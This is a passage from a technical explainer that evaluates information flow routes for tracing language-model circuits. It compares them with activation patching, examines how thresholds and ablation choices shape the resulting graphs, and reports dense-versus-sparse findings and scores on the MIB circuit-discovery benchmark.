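| Stored values | 15 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (two vectors per layer and position) | 0.55 MB | 37 MB |
| Attention weights | 0.03 MB | 144 MB |
| Sub-edge vectors | 27 MB | 111 GB |

In Llama 2-7B, the sub-edge vectors for 1,000 tokens would need about 4.2 terabytes.

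But a program doesn't have to hold all these vectors in memory at once, because the search examines one node at a time. At the last position of that prompt, a node in Llama 2-7B has 32,000 sub-edges, whose vectors take up 262 MB. The program can rebuild these vectors from the stored residual stream and attention weights, score them, and delete them before moving to the next node. This saves memory but requires extra computation, which depends on how many nodes the search reaches. With a low threshold, the search may reach most positions in most layers, and the work then grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, as the number of sub-edges does.

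## Do the routes contain the circuits found by activation patching?

The routes mostly contain the circuits, if one compares only the lists of attention heads. Ferrando and Voita checked two tasks for which other researchers had found a circuit in GPT-2 Small by patching. They extracted a route graph for each prompt at a threshold of 0.03, then calculated each head's activation frequency, the fraction of prompts whose graph contains at least one of the head's sub-edges.

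### The indirect-object task

On sentences like the one about Mary and John, most of the heads in the routes were also in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. In that circuit, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. The S-Inhibition heads use this information to steer the Name Mover heads, which copy "Mary".

Several other heads that aren't in the circuit were in the routes for nearly every prompt. To find out whether these heads were related to the task, Ferrando and Voita also extracted routes for contrasting sentences with three different names, and subtracted each head's frequency in those routes from its frequency in the ordinary ones. A head active on 90% of the ordinary sentences and 20% of the contrasting ones would score 0.7, and a head active on every sentence would score 0. The extra heads disappeared after the subtraction, which suggests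 that they do general work for both kinds of sentence.

The subtraction also removed heads that belong to the circuit. Previous-token heads, which copy information from each token to the next, were active on both kinds of sentence, so Ferrando and Voita conclude that they aren't specific to the task. Wang and colleagues included two of them because other heads rely on their output. They attach information about the first "John" to the word after it, and when "John" appears again, other heads find that word and so detect the repetition. Previous-token heads do the same copying in a three-name sentence, where no name is repeated, so they are equally active on both kinds of sentence even though the Mary sentence depends on their output.

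The match between routes and circuit is also fairly loose. Ferrando and Voita show the overlap in a chart but don't give a number. They count a head wherever it is active in the sentence, whereas the circuit includes each head only at specific positions. For example, an S-Inhibition head belongs to the circuit at the final "to", but a sub-edge from the same head at "store" would count as a match. Some overlap would also arise by chance. If the routes included half of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads at random, they would include, on average, 13 of the circuit's 26.

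### The greater-than task

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. They varied the noun, the century and the start year, and found that GPT-2 Small gave valid endings 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. Their circuit has seven attention heads and the last four feed-forward blocks. The heads copy the "32" to the end of the sentence, where the feed-forward blocks raise the scores of later years.

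Hanna and colleagues created a contrasting prompt by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. On this prompt, a component that normally favours years after 32 favours years after 01, many of which are wrong for the original sentence. The model kept 89.5% of its preference for valid years when they ran everything outside the circuit on the contrasting prompt. When they instead ran only the circuit on it, the preference flipped to −36.6 points.

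Ferrando and Voita found the circuit's heads among the most active in the routes, along with many others. They then extracted routes for the contrasting prompts, in which the start year ends in 01, and how often each head appeared in the routes hardly changed. Every head that was important for the original prompts was also important for these. When they used 00 instead, the overall pattern changed and the greater-than heads became less important.

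They also tried both tasks on OPT-125m, a Meta model with as many layers and heads as GPT-2 Small, and found similar routes. This is better evidence that the method is consistent than that it agrees with patching, because they compared the OPT-125m routes with those in GPT-2 Small, not with a circuit found in OPT-125m by patching.

### Is patching fragile?

Ferrando and Voita take the difference between 01 and 00 as evidence that patching is fragile. They reason that a model still has to apply greater-than after 01, since 00 would be a wrong answer, so the same heads should be active. They think this contradicts Hanna and colleagues, who found those heads using the 01 contrast. They conclude that patching results are subjective because they depend on which contrast a person chooses.

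The experiment compares how often heads pass the threshold on different prompts. It doesn't use patching, which measures how the prediction changes when an activation is replaced. On the 1732 prompt, a greater-than head moves "32" to the end of the sentence, and on the 1701 prompt it moves "01". The head is active on both prompts, so subtracting its activity on one from its activity on the other gives 0. Patching inserts the "01" into the run on the 1732 prompt, and the feed-forward blocks then favour years such as 1715. The head can therefore be equally active on both prompts and still matter under patching, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

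| Behaviour of a head | In the routes? | Difference in activation frequency | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same output on both prompts | yes | 0 | none |
| Is active on both, but carries different information | yes | 0 | can be large |
| Is active only on the original prompt | yes | large | can be large |

Their explanation for the 00 result is doubtful as well. Of the 100 two-digit endings, 98 are later than 01 and 99 are later than 00, so comparing years is almost equally useful in both cases. Tokenisation may be the cause. GPT-2 normally encodes "1700" as a single token but splits "1701" into "17" and "01". Hanna and colleagues excluded single-token years from their dataset for this reason. If the 00 prompts contained "1700" as one token, the greater-than heads had no separate two-digit token to attend to. If the prompts forced a split, the input was a token sequence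 that never occurs in ordinary text. Either could weaken the heads, whether or not the model still compared the years.

Defenders of patching have a more general reply, which is that the contrast defines the question. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that patching traces the difference between two prompts, so a different contrast should give a different answer. They list several contrasts for the indirect-object task. Adapted to the Mary sentence, three of them look like this:

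| Contrasting sentence | What changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave" | the right name and its position | components that track either |
| "When John and Mary …, Mary gave" | the right name, but not its position | components that track the name |
| "When Mary and John …, Alice gave" | no name occurs twice | components that depend on the repetition |

None of these answers is wrong, and a researcher who wants the whole circuit has to try several contrasts, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend. Similarly, the 01 contrast finds the components that make the model's answer depend on the start year, but it would miss any that do the same thing for every year.

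This reply works when two contrasts test different things, but not when the circuit changes even though the question stays the same. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied a refined version of edge attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut described earlier, and found that the circuit changed when they drew a new batch of sentences from the same source. They could reduce this variation by estimating the effects more carefully, so at least part of it is a fault of the method.

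They also found that the circuit depends on the wording. When they tested GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Wording also mattered on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and they argue that the model itself uses different circuits for different wordings. If so, route graphs should show the same variation, since it isn't an error of patching. Averaging activation frequencies over many templates would then combine several circuits into one list of heads.

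The contrast matters much more in some cases than in others. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of building contrasts for a protein model and found that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a circuit of 141 edges with a faithfulness of 0.95 on the prompts designed for it, but faithfulness was poor when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or dataset averages.

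Ferrando and Voita therefore have a good argument for the plain route graph, which needs no contrast, but it doesn't extend to their subtraction, which needs one as much as patching does. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used a similar subtraction to look for features in Google's Gemma-2-2B behind sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions. When the contrast was ordinary text from Wikipedia or the web, the search failed completely, because the subtraction couldn't separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format.

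### Contribution and effect

Routes and patching can disagree even with an ideal contrast, because routes measure how much a head contributes to a vector, while patching measures how much it affects the answer. For example, in the intact model, three Name Mover heads do more than any other heads to write "Mary" at the final position. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the right name's lead over the giver's name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

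A contribution can also lose its effect in an ordinary run if a later component cancels it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found heads in a four-layer model that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. An earlier head's vector may make up a large part of the node it enters yet be almost absent from the final vector. The route search could still keep that head's edge, because it scores each edge only by its share of the next node.

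Conversely, the S-Inhibition heads affect the answer without writing it. At the final "to", these four heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". They pass on the name and the position where it first occurred, and Wang and colleagues found that the position mattered more. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads' influence on the Name Movers, the Name Movers paid more attention to "John" and the lead of "Mary" shrank.

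A head of this kind can redirect a Name Mover's attention with a short vector, if the vector points in a direction to which the Name Mover's query matrix is sensitive. For example, if the Name Mover would otherwise split its attention equally between the two names, lowering the match score for "John" by 2 raises the softmax weight on "Mary" from 50% to 88%. If the vector's share of the node is below the threshold, the route graph will omit the head, even though it determined which name got most of the attention.

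### Self-repair

When the Name Movers are ablated, other heads take over. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. Ferrando and Voita see avoiding self-repair as an advantage of their method.

The problem is not limited to one task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads in several families of models on general text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the correct next token, with how much that score dropped when they replaced the output with one from unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for about 0.3.

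Many heads in the later layers showed such repair. It was rarely complete, and it varied too much from token to token for a simple correction to work. Sometimes the model predicted the token better after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to layer normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains influences the scores more.

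Self-repair usually makes ablation understate a head's importance but doesn't hide it completely, though the Name Movers are an extreme case. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect, so about 30% was still measurable.

Redundancy causes a similar problem. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions systematically miss causes when several are present and each would be enough alone. If two heads both supply "Mary" and either would do, removing just one changes little, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. A route graph can show both heads, which better describes what happened in that run.

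The route graph doesn't test whether the model needed either head. It would look much the same if one head supplied the name and the other added a vector of similar size that no later component used. It also can't show a backup head that becomes active only after an ablation. Ferrando and Voita's method therefore avoids the problem of self-repair only because it doesn't test what would happen if a head were missing. Anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by editing or removing a head still has to intervene to find that out.

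### Routes beside path patching, in English and Chinese

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, used both information flow routes and path patching to test whether language models handle English and Chinese with the same components. Path patching is a version of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen connections. They added routes because the circuit that path patching finds depends heavily on the design of the prompt pairs. But they note that routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components, and that researchers had less experience of what to expect from the routes method.

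They first gave BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, 50 examples of the indirect-object task in English and 50 in Chinese, using the same threshold of 0.03. The activation frequencies of its heads in the two languages had a correlation of 0.72. Consistent with this, path patching found largely the same heads doing the same jobs in both languages.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues compared the English indirect-object task with an unrelated English task about verb tenses. The correlation was lower but still 0.48. Many of the heads the two tasks shared were also active on the Chinese sentences, so they suspect that these heads are generic, although they didn't test this. A correlation between two sets of routes therefore needs a baseline like this one, because part of it may come from heads that are active on almost any text.

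The tense task also showed why the two methods are useful together. The prompts had the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", and the model, Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, had to supply "walked". Chinese verbs don't change with tense, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't build contrasting pairs in Chinese and used path patching only in English. There it picked out two heads in layer 19 that favour past-tense words in general. The routes agreed for one of them, head 19.4, which was often active in English but not in Chinese. (The Chinese result is less certain, because the right verb was the model's top prediction on only 26% of the Chinese prompts.)

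But favouring the past tense isn't enough to produce "walked" instead of "jumped". By checking which words each head promotes, Zhang and colleagues found three heads in layer 21 that copy the verb. These heads got less weight in path patching, probably because both prompts in a pair use the same verb. In the routes, the copy head that Zhang and colleagues highlight was about equally active in English and Chinese.

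They then ablated each group:

| Ablated heads | Correct past-tense verb, English | Present-tense verb, English | Correct verb, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads | almost unchanged | up 83 ranks | up 5 ranks |
| Copy heads | down 142 ranks | down 221 ranks | down 202 ranks |

The ranks are positions in the model's ordering of all possible next tokens, averaged over the prompts. By this measure, predicting the correct verb depended far more on the copy heads than on the two heads that path patching had ranked highest. This is good evidence for Ferrando and Voita's claim that a contrast can leave out components that the prediction depends on. The routes included such a component without a contrast, but Zhang and colleagues had to ablate the copy heads to find out how much the model relied on them.

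## How does the threshold change what the graph shows?

Lowering the threshold τ can only add edges to a route graph, because an edge that passes a high threshold also passes a lower one. But the graph can grow in jumps. The invented two-layer model from earlier, which reads "Thank you very", has a full graph of 24 edges. At τ = 0.04, the search never reached the node for "you" after layer 1. Suppose the two edges entering this node have shares of 0.10 (residual) and 0.90 (feed-forward).

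| τ | Edges kept | Input tokens in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 5 | "very" |
| 0.20 | 9 | "Thank", "very" |
| 0.04 | 10 | all three |
| 0.025 | 16 | all three |
| 0.01 | 17 | all three |

At a threshold of 0.28, a reader would conclude that the model used only "very". Lowering the threshold from 0.04 to 0.025 lets only two more edges pass, but one leads to the node for "you", which brings in four others. The last seven edges never appear because they enter nodes that aren't connected to the prediction.

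Ferrando and Voita used a threshold of 0.04 for their drawing of the Mary sentence, 0.03 for counting active heads in GPT-2 Small, and 0.01 for both drawings and counts in Llama 2-7B. They give no rule for choosing these values, and their interactive tool lets the user set the threshold.

### What counts as a large share?

A natural yardstick is the share each contribution would have if all were equal. This depends on the number of heads and on how many tokens a position can attend to:

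| Node after attention | Contributions | Equal share | τ | τ ÷ equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, token 1 | 13 | 0.077 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 Small, token 15 | 181 | 0.0055 | 0.03 | 5.4 |
| Llama 2-7B, token 30 | 961 | 0.0010 | 0.01 | 9.6 |
| Llama 2-7B, token 1,000 | 32,001 | 0.00003 | 0.01 | 320 |

Relative to the average contribution, the threshold of 0.01 for Llama 2-7B on a 30-token text is stricter than 0.03 on the Mary prompt, even though it is the lower number. Strictness also varies within a single graph. At the first token of the Mary prompt, a below-average contribution can pass, while at the final "to" a contribution must be more than five times the average. The residual connection makes the threshold stricter still for the other contributions. If it accounts for 0.60 of the node at "to", the 180 sub-edges share the other 0.40, and a sub-edge must contribute 13.5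 times their average to pass.

Because shares add up to 1, no more than 33 contributions to a node can exceed 0.03, and no more than 99 can exceed 0.01, however long the prompt is. The threshold therefore keeps the graph small, but it also hides heads that spread their attention over many tokens. A head that supplies 20% of a node by drawing equally on 1,000 tokens has sub-edges of 0.0002 each, so it would be missing from the graph at any of Ferrando and Voita's thresholds. This means a head's activation frequency on short sentences is not comparable with its frequency on long documents.

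One could instead set τ to a multiple of the equal share, but this would remove the limit on the graph's size. At token 1,000 in Llama 2-7B, five times the equal share is about 0.00016, and up to 6,400 contributions to a single node could exceed that threshold.

By contrast, a threshold of 0.03 is too low for feed-forward blocks. Their equal share is 0.50, so the threshold excludes only blocks that contribute almost nothing. This is a good reason to give them a separate threshold.

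### Filtering before or after adding up the heads

Suppose all 12 heads of a GPT-2 Small layer carry information from "Mary" to "to", and each has a share of 0.004. Adding up the heads before applying a threshold of 0.03 keeps the edge, because its total importance is 0.048. Applying the same threshold to each head separately removes all 12 sub-edges, so the edge disappears.

Ferrando and Voita filtered first and then rescaled the remaining shares. Rescaling can't lower a share, so an edge survives whenever at least one of its sub-edges passes the threshold. (For the edge from a position to itself, the residual connection can also be enough.) Every such edge would also survive if they had added up the heads' shares first, so filtering first always gives the same graph or a smaller one. It leaves out connections that many heads each carry weakly. In the extreme case, 12 heads with shares of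 0.029 each would together supply 35% of a node and not appear in the graph.

They report no significant difference in their experiments, which suggests that such connections were rare there, although they give no figures. Filtering first also suits their head counts, because it determines which heads are active as well as which tokens are connected.

In *Harmonic Circuit*, Yu and Xia (2026) instead added up the heads' vectors before scoring them, as ALTI does, to trace chord progressions in two models that write music as text. The score then includes the combined effect of weak heads that push in the same direction.

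### Testing whether the graph is large enough

One can test a threshold in the same way as a circuit, by ablating everything outside the graph. Kervadec and colleagues did this in January 2026 for the 13 Qwen, OLMo 2 and Mistral models mentioned earlier. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages, averaging 20 words each, and 15 thresholds ranging from 0.0000001 to 1. For each graph, they reran the model with all edges outside it set to zero.

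They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the reduced model gives every token the same probability as the full model, and 1 if the two have no possible token in common. Here is an invented example for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet":

| Next token | Full model | Reduced model | Difference |
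|---|---|---|---|
| "are" | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| "is" | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| all others together | 0.58 | 0.958 | 0.378 |

If every other token gained probability, the distance is (0.36 + 0.018 + 0.378) ÷ 2 = 0.378. Kervadec and colleagues preferred this distance to the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit and can depend heavily on very unlikely tokens.

The error fell roughly in a straight line as the graphs grew, with no size at which they suddenly became good enough. At τ = 0.001, the graphs for OLMo2-7B kept 30% of all edges on average. These graphs reproduced the most likely token but at most the top 20% of the probability. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that language models generally compute densely, and that the search for small circuits rests on a doubtful assumption.

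Two experiments tested the edge selection on OLMo2-7B with 1,000 passages. The first compared the selected graphs with random connected graphs of the same size that included all residual edges. The selected graphs had lower error at every size. The second deleted the selected edges, except the residual connections, and kept the rest. This damaged the prediction more than deleting random edges did. The method therefore found edges that matter, but neither experiment shows that it found the smallest sufficient set.

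Some texts also need larger graphs than others. Kervadec and colleagues measured this with computation density, the area under a passage's curve of error against graph size. If error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the graph grows, the density is 0.5. In OLMo2-7B, a passage about a listener who found some music "downright painful" scored 0.5, and one about the history of mathematics in social analysis scored 0.8. Models tended to agree on which passages were dense, with a mean rank correlation of 0.48 between pairs. Density was higher for rare words, and slightly higher when the model was uncertain. It fell as the context grew longer in three of the five models tested for this.

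A single threshold can therefore give an adequate graph for one sentence but not for another. When two sentences' graphs differ in size at the same τ, you can't tell from size alone which graph explains more of its prediction.

The error may also come partly from the test itself. Kervadec and colleagues caution that setting edges to zero can produce internal vectors unlike any that occur in normal use. If later layers handle such vectors badly, the error rises even when the graph contains the relevant information, and the model looks denser than it is. Replacing each deleted edge with its average would disturb the vectors less, but they left this for future work.

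### Length as a rival to proximity

The thresholds in this experiment are not comparable with Ferrando and Voita's, because Kervadec and colleagues replaced proximity with L1 length and didn't normalize it. A τ of 0.001 here means a vector with an L1 length of 0.001 rather than 0.1% of a node.

Length should do well on this test because removing a single contribution from a node moves the node by exactly that contribution's length, whatever its direction. Proximity gives a score of 0 to a long vector that opposes the node, so the search drops it and the node moves a long way. The poor results with proximity are good evidence for using length to decide which edges a reduced model needs, but weaker evidence about which contributions best describe what a node is made of, which is what proximity was designed to measure.

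The same team compared the scores again in May 2026, in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues). L1 and L2 length generally did better than proximity and cosine similarity, which considers only direction. But the team changed proximity in an important way. Ferrando and Voita replace negative scores with 0, while Kervadec and colleagues raised all the scores at a node by the size of the lowest one.

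This can make the shares more equal. Suppose a node has 181 contributions. The residual connection scores 60, one head scores −2, and the other 179 score 0. With the original rule, the residual connection gets 100% of the importance. With the shifted rule, its score becomes 62 and each of the 179 gets 2, so its share falls to 15%. The order within the node stays the same, but the search in the May paper compares shares across nodes, so it may explore other nodes first. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the original score would have performed.

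### From dense to sparse in four months

The more important result in the May paper is that it reverses the January conclusion. Kervadec and colleagues now found "pervasive sparsity" in 10 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including OLMo2-7B. They still used L1 length and total variation distance, and still set the other edges to zero, but they selected the edges differently:

| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
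|---|---|---|
| Score | L1 length | L1 length ÷ total length of all contributions to the node |
| Edges kept | all above a threshold | the strongest available, until a fixed number is reached |
| Average passage | 20 words | 40 words |
| Enough for the most likely token | about 30% of edges (OLMo2-7B) | about 0.1% |
| Conclusion | dense | sparse |

In the new search, the error fell steeply as graphs grew from 0.01% to 1% of all edges. At 1%, the graphs reproduced the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Reproducing more than 60% took about ten times as many edges. So a small graph can be enough to explain which token the model ranks first, but the full set of probabilities depends on a much larger part of the model.

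The May paper doesn't cite the January one, so readers have to infer the reason for the change from the methods. The score is a likely reason. If the heads in one layer write vectors ten times as long as those in another, an absolute threshold low enough to include the second layer's strongest heads will also include many weak heads from the first. Attention makes up more than 99% of all edges, so the graph quickly becomes huge. Dividing by the total length at each node removes this difference in scale.

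The May result should replace the January one as the estimate of how many edges suffice for the most likely token. A search that needs 30% of the edges shows only that 30% is enough, and a better search could still find a smaller set. Kervadec and colleagues warned in January that a better method might give a lower density. The other January findings held up better. Density still rose with uncertainty and for rare words, and the mean correlation between models was 0.52.

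The new experiment also had somewhat stronger checks. The random graphs were now built by adding residual and feed-forward edges before any attention edges, because random selection alone would rarely include a feed-forward block. The selected graphs still did better at every size. Deleting the selected edges, other than residual ones, had little effect when they made up less than 0.01% of the graph, but caused large errors above that. Kervadec and colleagues also removed attention edges before the softmax, so that the remaining attention weights still summed to 1, and got consistent results.

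The size of the graph also determined which parts of the model it contained. In Qwen3-14B, graphs with less than 0.01% of the edges consisted almost entirely of connections in the last layers. At 0.1%, the early and early-middle layers supplied 80% of the graph's edges, and only about half of its edges were attention edges. Larger graphs added more edges from late layers and more attention edges. Someone who looks at only one graph could therefore conclude that the model does its important work in the last layers or in the earlier ones, depending on the graph's size.

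The graphs at 0.1% were also fairly similar from one passage to another. In the same model, the fifth of components that appeared most often accounted for 80% of the edges. A small graph may therefore show more about how the model processes text in general than about the particular sentence.

Even a graph that keeps only 0.1% of the edges is too big to read. Kervadec and colleagues calculate that a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million edges for a 100-token input, so 0.1% would be 5,000. A drawing with a few dozen edges can show the largest contributions, but those edges alone probably can't reproduce the prediction.

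### A circuit of 200 neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the claim that computation is dense, reported very small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". A neuron here is one of the 14,336 numbers in the wider inner layer of a feed-forward block, and the model's 32 blocks have about 459,000 neurons at every token position.

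They replaced the activations of all other neurons with averages. When they used zeros instead, neurons still gave the smallest circuits of the representations they compared, so the type of ablation probably explains less of the disagreement with Kervadec and colleagues than two other differences do.

One difference is that the two studies measured sparsity in almost entirely different parts of the model. Arora and colleagues ablated only feed-forward neurons in this test and left the attention heads running. In the graphs of Kervadec and colleagues, nearly all the edges are attention edges. A single edge represents an entire feed-forward block at one position, so a graph that keeps this edge keeps all 14,336 of the block's neurons.

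The other is the measure of success. Arora and colleagues measured how much higher the model scored one verb form than the other. In the invented example above, the reduced model makes "are" a tenth as likely as the full model does, but both models rate "are" 20 times as likely as "is". The reduced model would therefore score perfectly on the verb test, even though its prediction as a whole differs from the full model's by a total variation distance of 0.378.

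The circuit also looks much less sparse if one counts edges. Arora and colleagues tested how many of the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons the model needed. Their best method required about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show how much this distinction can matter. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying repeated text from five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters in Pythia, a family of open research models. They tested each circuit once with only its selected edges, and once with every outgoing edge of the components where those edges begin. The extra edges raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Anyone who reports that a small circuit reproduces a behaviour should therefore say which connections remained in the test.

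The January papers contradicted each other less than their titles suggest, and the May result resolves much of the remaining conflict. A small part of the model can be enough to determine the top token or the form of a verb, but the exact probabilities of all the other tokens depend on many more connections.

### Choosing a threshold in practice

Some methods avoid a fixed threshold. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which builds graphs from a different attribution score, offers the option of keeping a fixed fraction of the total relevance between each pair of layers. Applied to single nodes, a rule that keeps 90% would work as follows:

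| Shares at the node | Kept at τ = 0.03 | Kept to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 100 shares of 0.001 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.30 and 70 shares of 0.01 | 1 | 61 |

The fixed threshold makes the second node look simpler than the first, even though its information comes from many more places. The 90% rule shows this difference but gives a larger graph.

Yu and Xia's search repeatedly adds the strongest available edge and stops once every input token is in the graph, so the graph's size depends on the tokens. They used it to explain how the music models predict the final chord of a progression. The resulting graphs had fewer than 6% of the edges between different tokens, and setting the attention along these edges to zero removed most of the models' ability to name the chord. Removing the same number of random edges changed almost nothing, but this is a weak comparison because most attention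 edges contribute very little. A drawback of the stopping rule is that irrelevant tokens must also enter the graph, and the search may add many unneeded edges before reaching them.

Keeping a fixed number of edges, as in the May experiment, makes graphs of different sentences the same size, but their accuracy still differs. A benchmark can average over many sizes, but someone who wants to read one graph has to choose a size.

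It is safest to try a range of thresholds and report the size and error of each graph. For each τ, this means counting the edges, running the model with only those edges, and recording the total variation distance and whether the top token stays the same. It also helps to compare the error with that of a random graph of equal size that keeps the residual and feed-forward edges. A user can then pick the smallest graph that meets a stated goal, such as keeping "Mary" as the top prediction, and others can see what the graph leaves out.

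These test runs take most of the computing time. For a model with 13 billion parameters on an Nvidia A30 GPU, Kervadec and colleagues needed about 80 seconds per 40-word passage to score the edges and 30 seconds to extract graphs of 26 sizes. Testing all 26 took another 19 minutes. This is practical for a few sentences, but their 5,000 passages took 66 days of computation.

The report should also state the score, whether filtering came before or after adding up the heads, and what replaced the deleted edges, since τ = 0.01 has no fixed meaning without them. For claims about a whole task, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit several times and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. One can do the same with route graphs from different prompts, and check whether an edge remains when τ is slightly higher. An edge that appears only in a narrow range of thresholds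 is weak evidence for any claim about how the model works.

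## How do the routes score on a benchmark of circuit discovery?

Information flow routes do far worse than gradient-based methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), and in some tests they do worse than random circuits. MIB appeared in 2025 and lets researchers compare circuit-finding methods using the same models, tasks and scores.

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the tasks:

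- indirect objects, as in the Mary sentence
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions that the prompt itself answers, such as the colour of a box after "A box is brown"
- multiple-choice science questions at school level, in an easy and a hard set

MIB includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. This leaves 11 combinations of task and model, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

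### Swapping in the contrasting prompt

Each prompt has a fixed partner with a different answer. To test a circuit, MIB runs the model on the original prompt but gives everything outside the circuit the values it has on the partner. It then measures the lead, which is the score of the original answer minus the score of the partner's answer:

faithfulness = (lead with the circuit − lead with everything swapped) ÷ (lead of the full model − lead with everything swapped)

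For example, suppose the original prompt contains the sum 13 + 25 and its partner contains 13 + 26. The full model scores "38" 4 points above "39", and swapping everything changes this lead to −4. If a circuit restores the lead to 2, its faithfulness is (2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75.

Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components favouring "39" may favour "38" more strongly than the full model does. It is negative if the circuit favours "39" even more than the model does with everything swapped.

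### Two scores from one curve

MIB measures faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and joins the results into a curve that ends with the full model at 100%. The area under this curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. The area between the curve and a constant faithfulness of 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), for which lower is better. Here is an invented curve with fewer sizes:

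| Edges kept | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Linear interpolation between the points in each column gives a CPR of 0.83 and a CMD of 0.33. The overshoot at 50% improves the CPR but worsens the CMD. Arad and colleagues consider CPR more useful for finding circuits that perform a task well, and CMD more useful for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes. So CMD is the fairer score for a method that aims to explain predictions.

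Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a random order of components scores about 0.25 on CPR, rather than 0. Its circuits have a faithfulness near 0 at 50% of the model and reach 1 at 100%, because the circuit is then the whole model. The triangle under the line between those two points has an area of 0.25, which leaves a CMD of 0.75.

The same arithmetic gives large circuits most of the weight. Sizes between 50% and 100% make up half of the range, and sizes below 10% only a tenth. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) objects that the step from 1% to 2% counts no more than the step from 50% to 51%, where nearly every method has already recovered the behaviour. A method's MIB score therefore depends little on how well it does with a few dozen edges. But when a method has a poor CMD, even its large circuits fail to reproduce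 the model's preference, which is a more basic problem.

### Turning the routes into one circuit per task

MIB requires one circuit for a whole task instead of a graph for each prompt. Its version of Ferrando and Voita's method gives one score, covering all prompts and positions, to each pair of components in which the later one can read the earlier one's output. A route from "Mary" to the final "to" therefore becomes a link between two components, with no record of the words it connected.

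The scores also need a special search. Gradient-based methods estimate how much each edge affects the same quantity, the lead, so one can rank all the edges and keep the top ones. Shares can't be ranked this way because they add up to 1 at every node. If a head had no influence on the output but got 90% of its input from one earlier component, that edge would rank above one that supplies 30% of the final vector.

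MIB therefore builds these circuits with a greedy search, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. This keeps out components that aren't connected to the output. But once a component is in the circuit, the search ranks its incoming edges against the output's by score alone, even if the component itself contributes little.

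### The gradient-based competitors

Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the lead with respect to that activation. This estimate fails where the lead has stopped responding to small changes. Suppose the lead rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. If the activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on its partner, replacing the 2 with the 0 lowers the lead by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

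A refinement, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives the correct effect, 1. A version called EAP-IG-inputs moves the input embeddings step by step from one prompt to the other. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the best of MIB's original methods overall.

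### Where the routes do worse than chance

The table gives CMD scores, so lower is better. "EAP with averages" uses average activations instead of those from the contrasting prompt.

| Task and model | Random circuits | Information flow routes | EAP with averages | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
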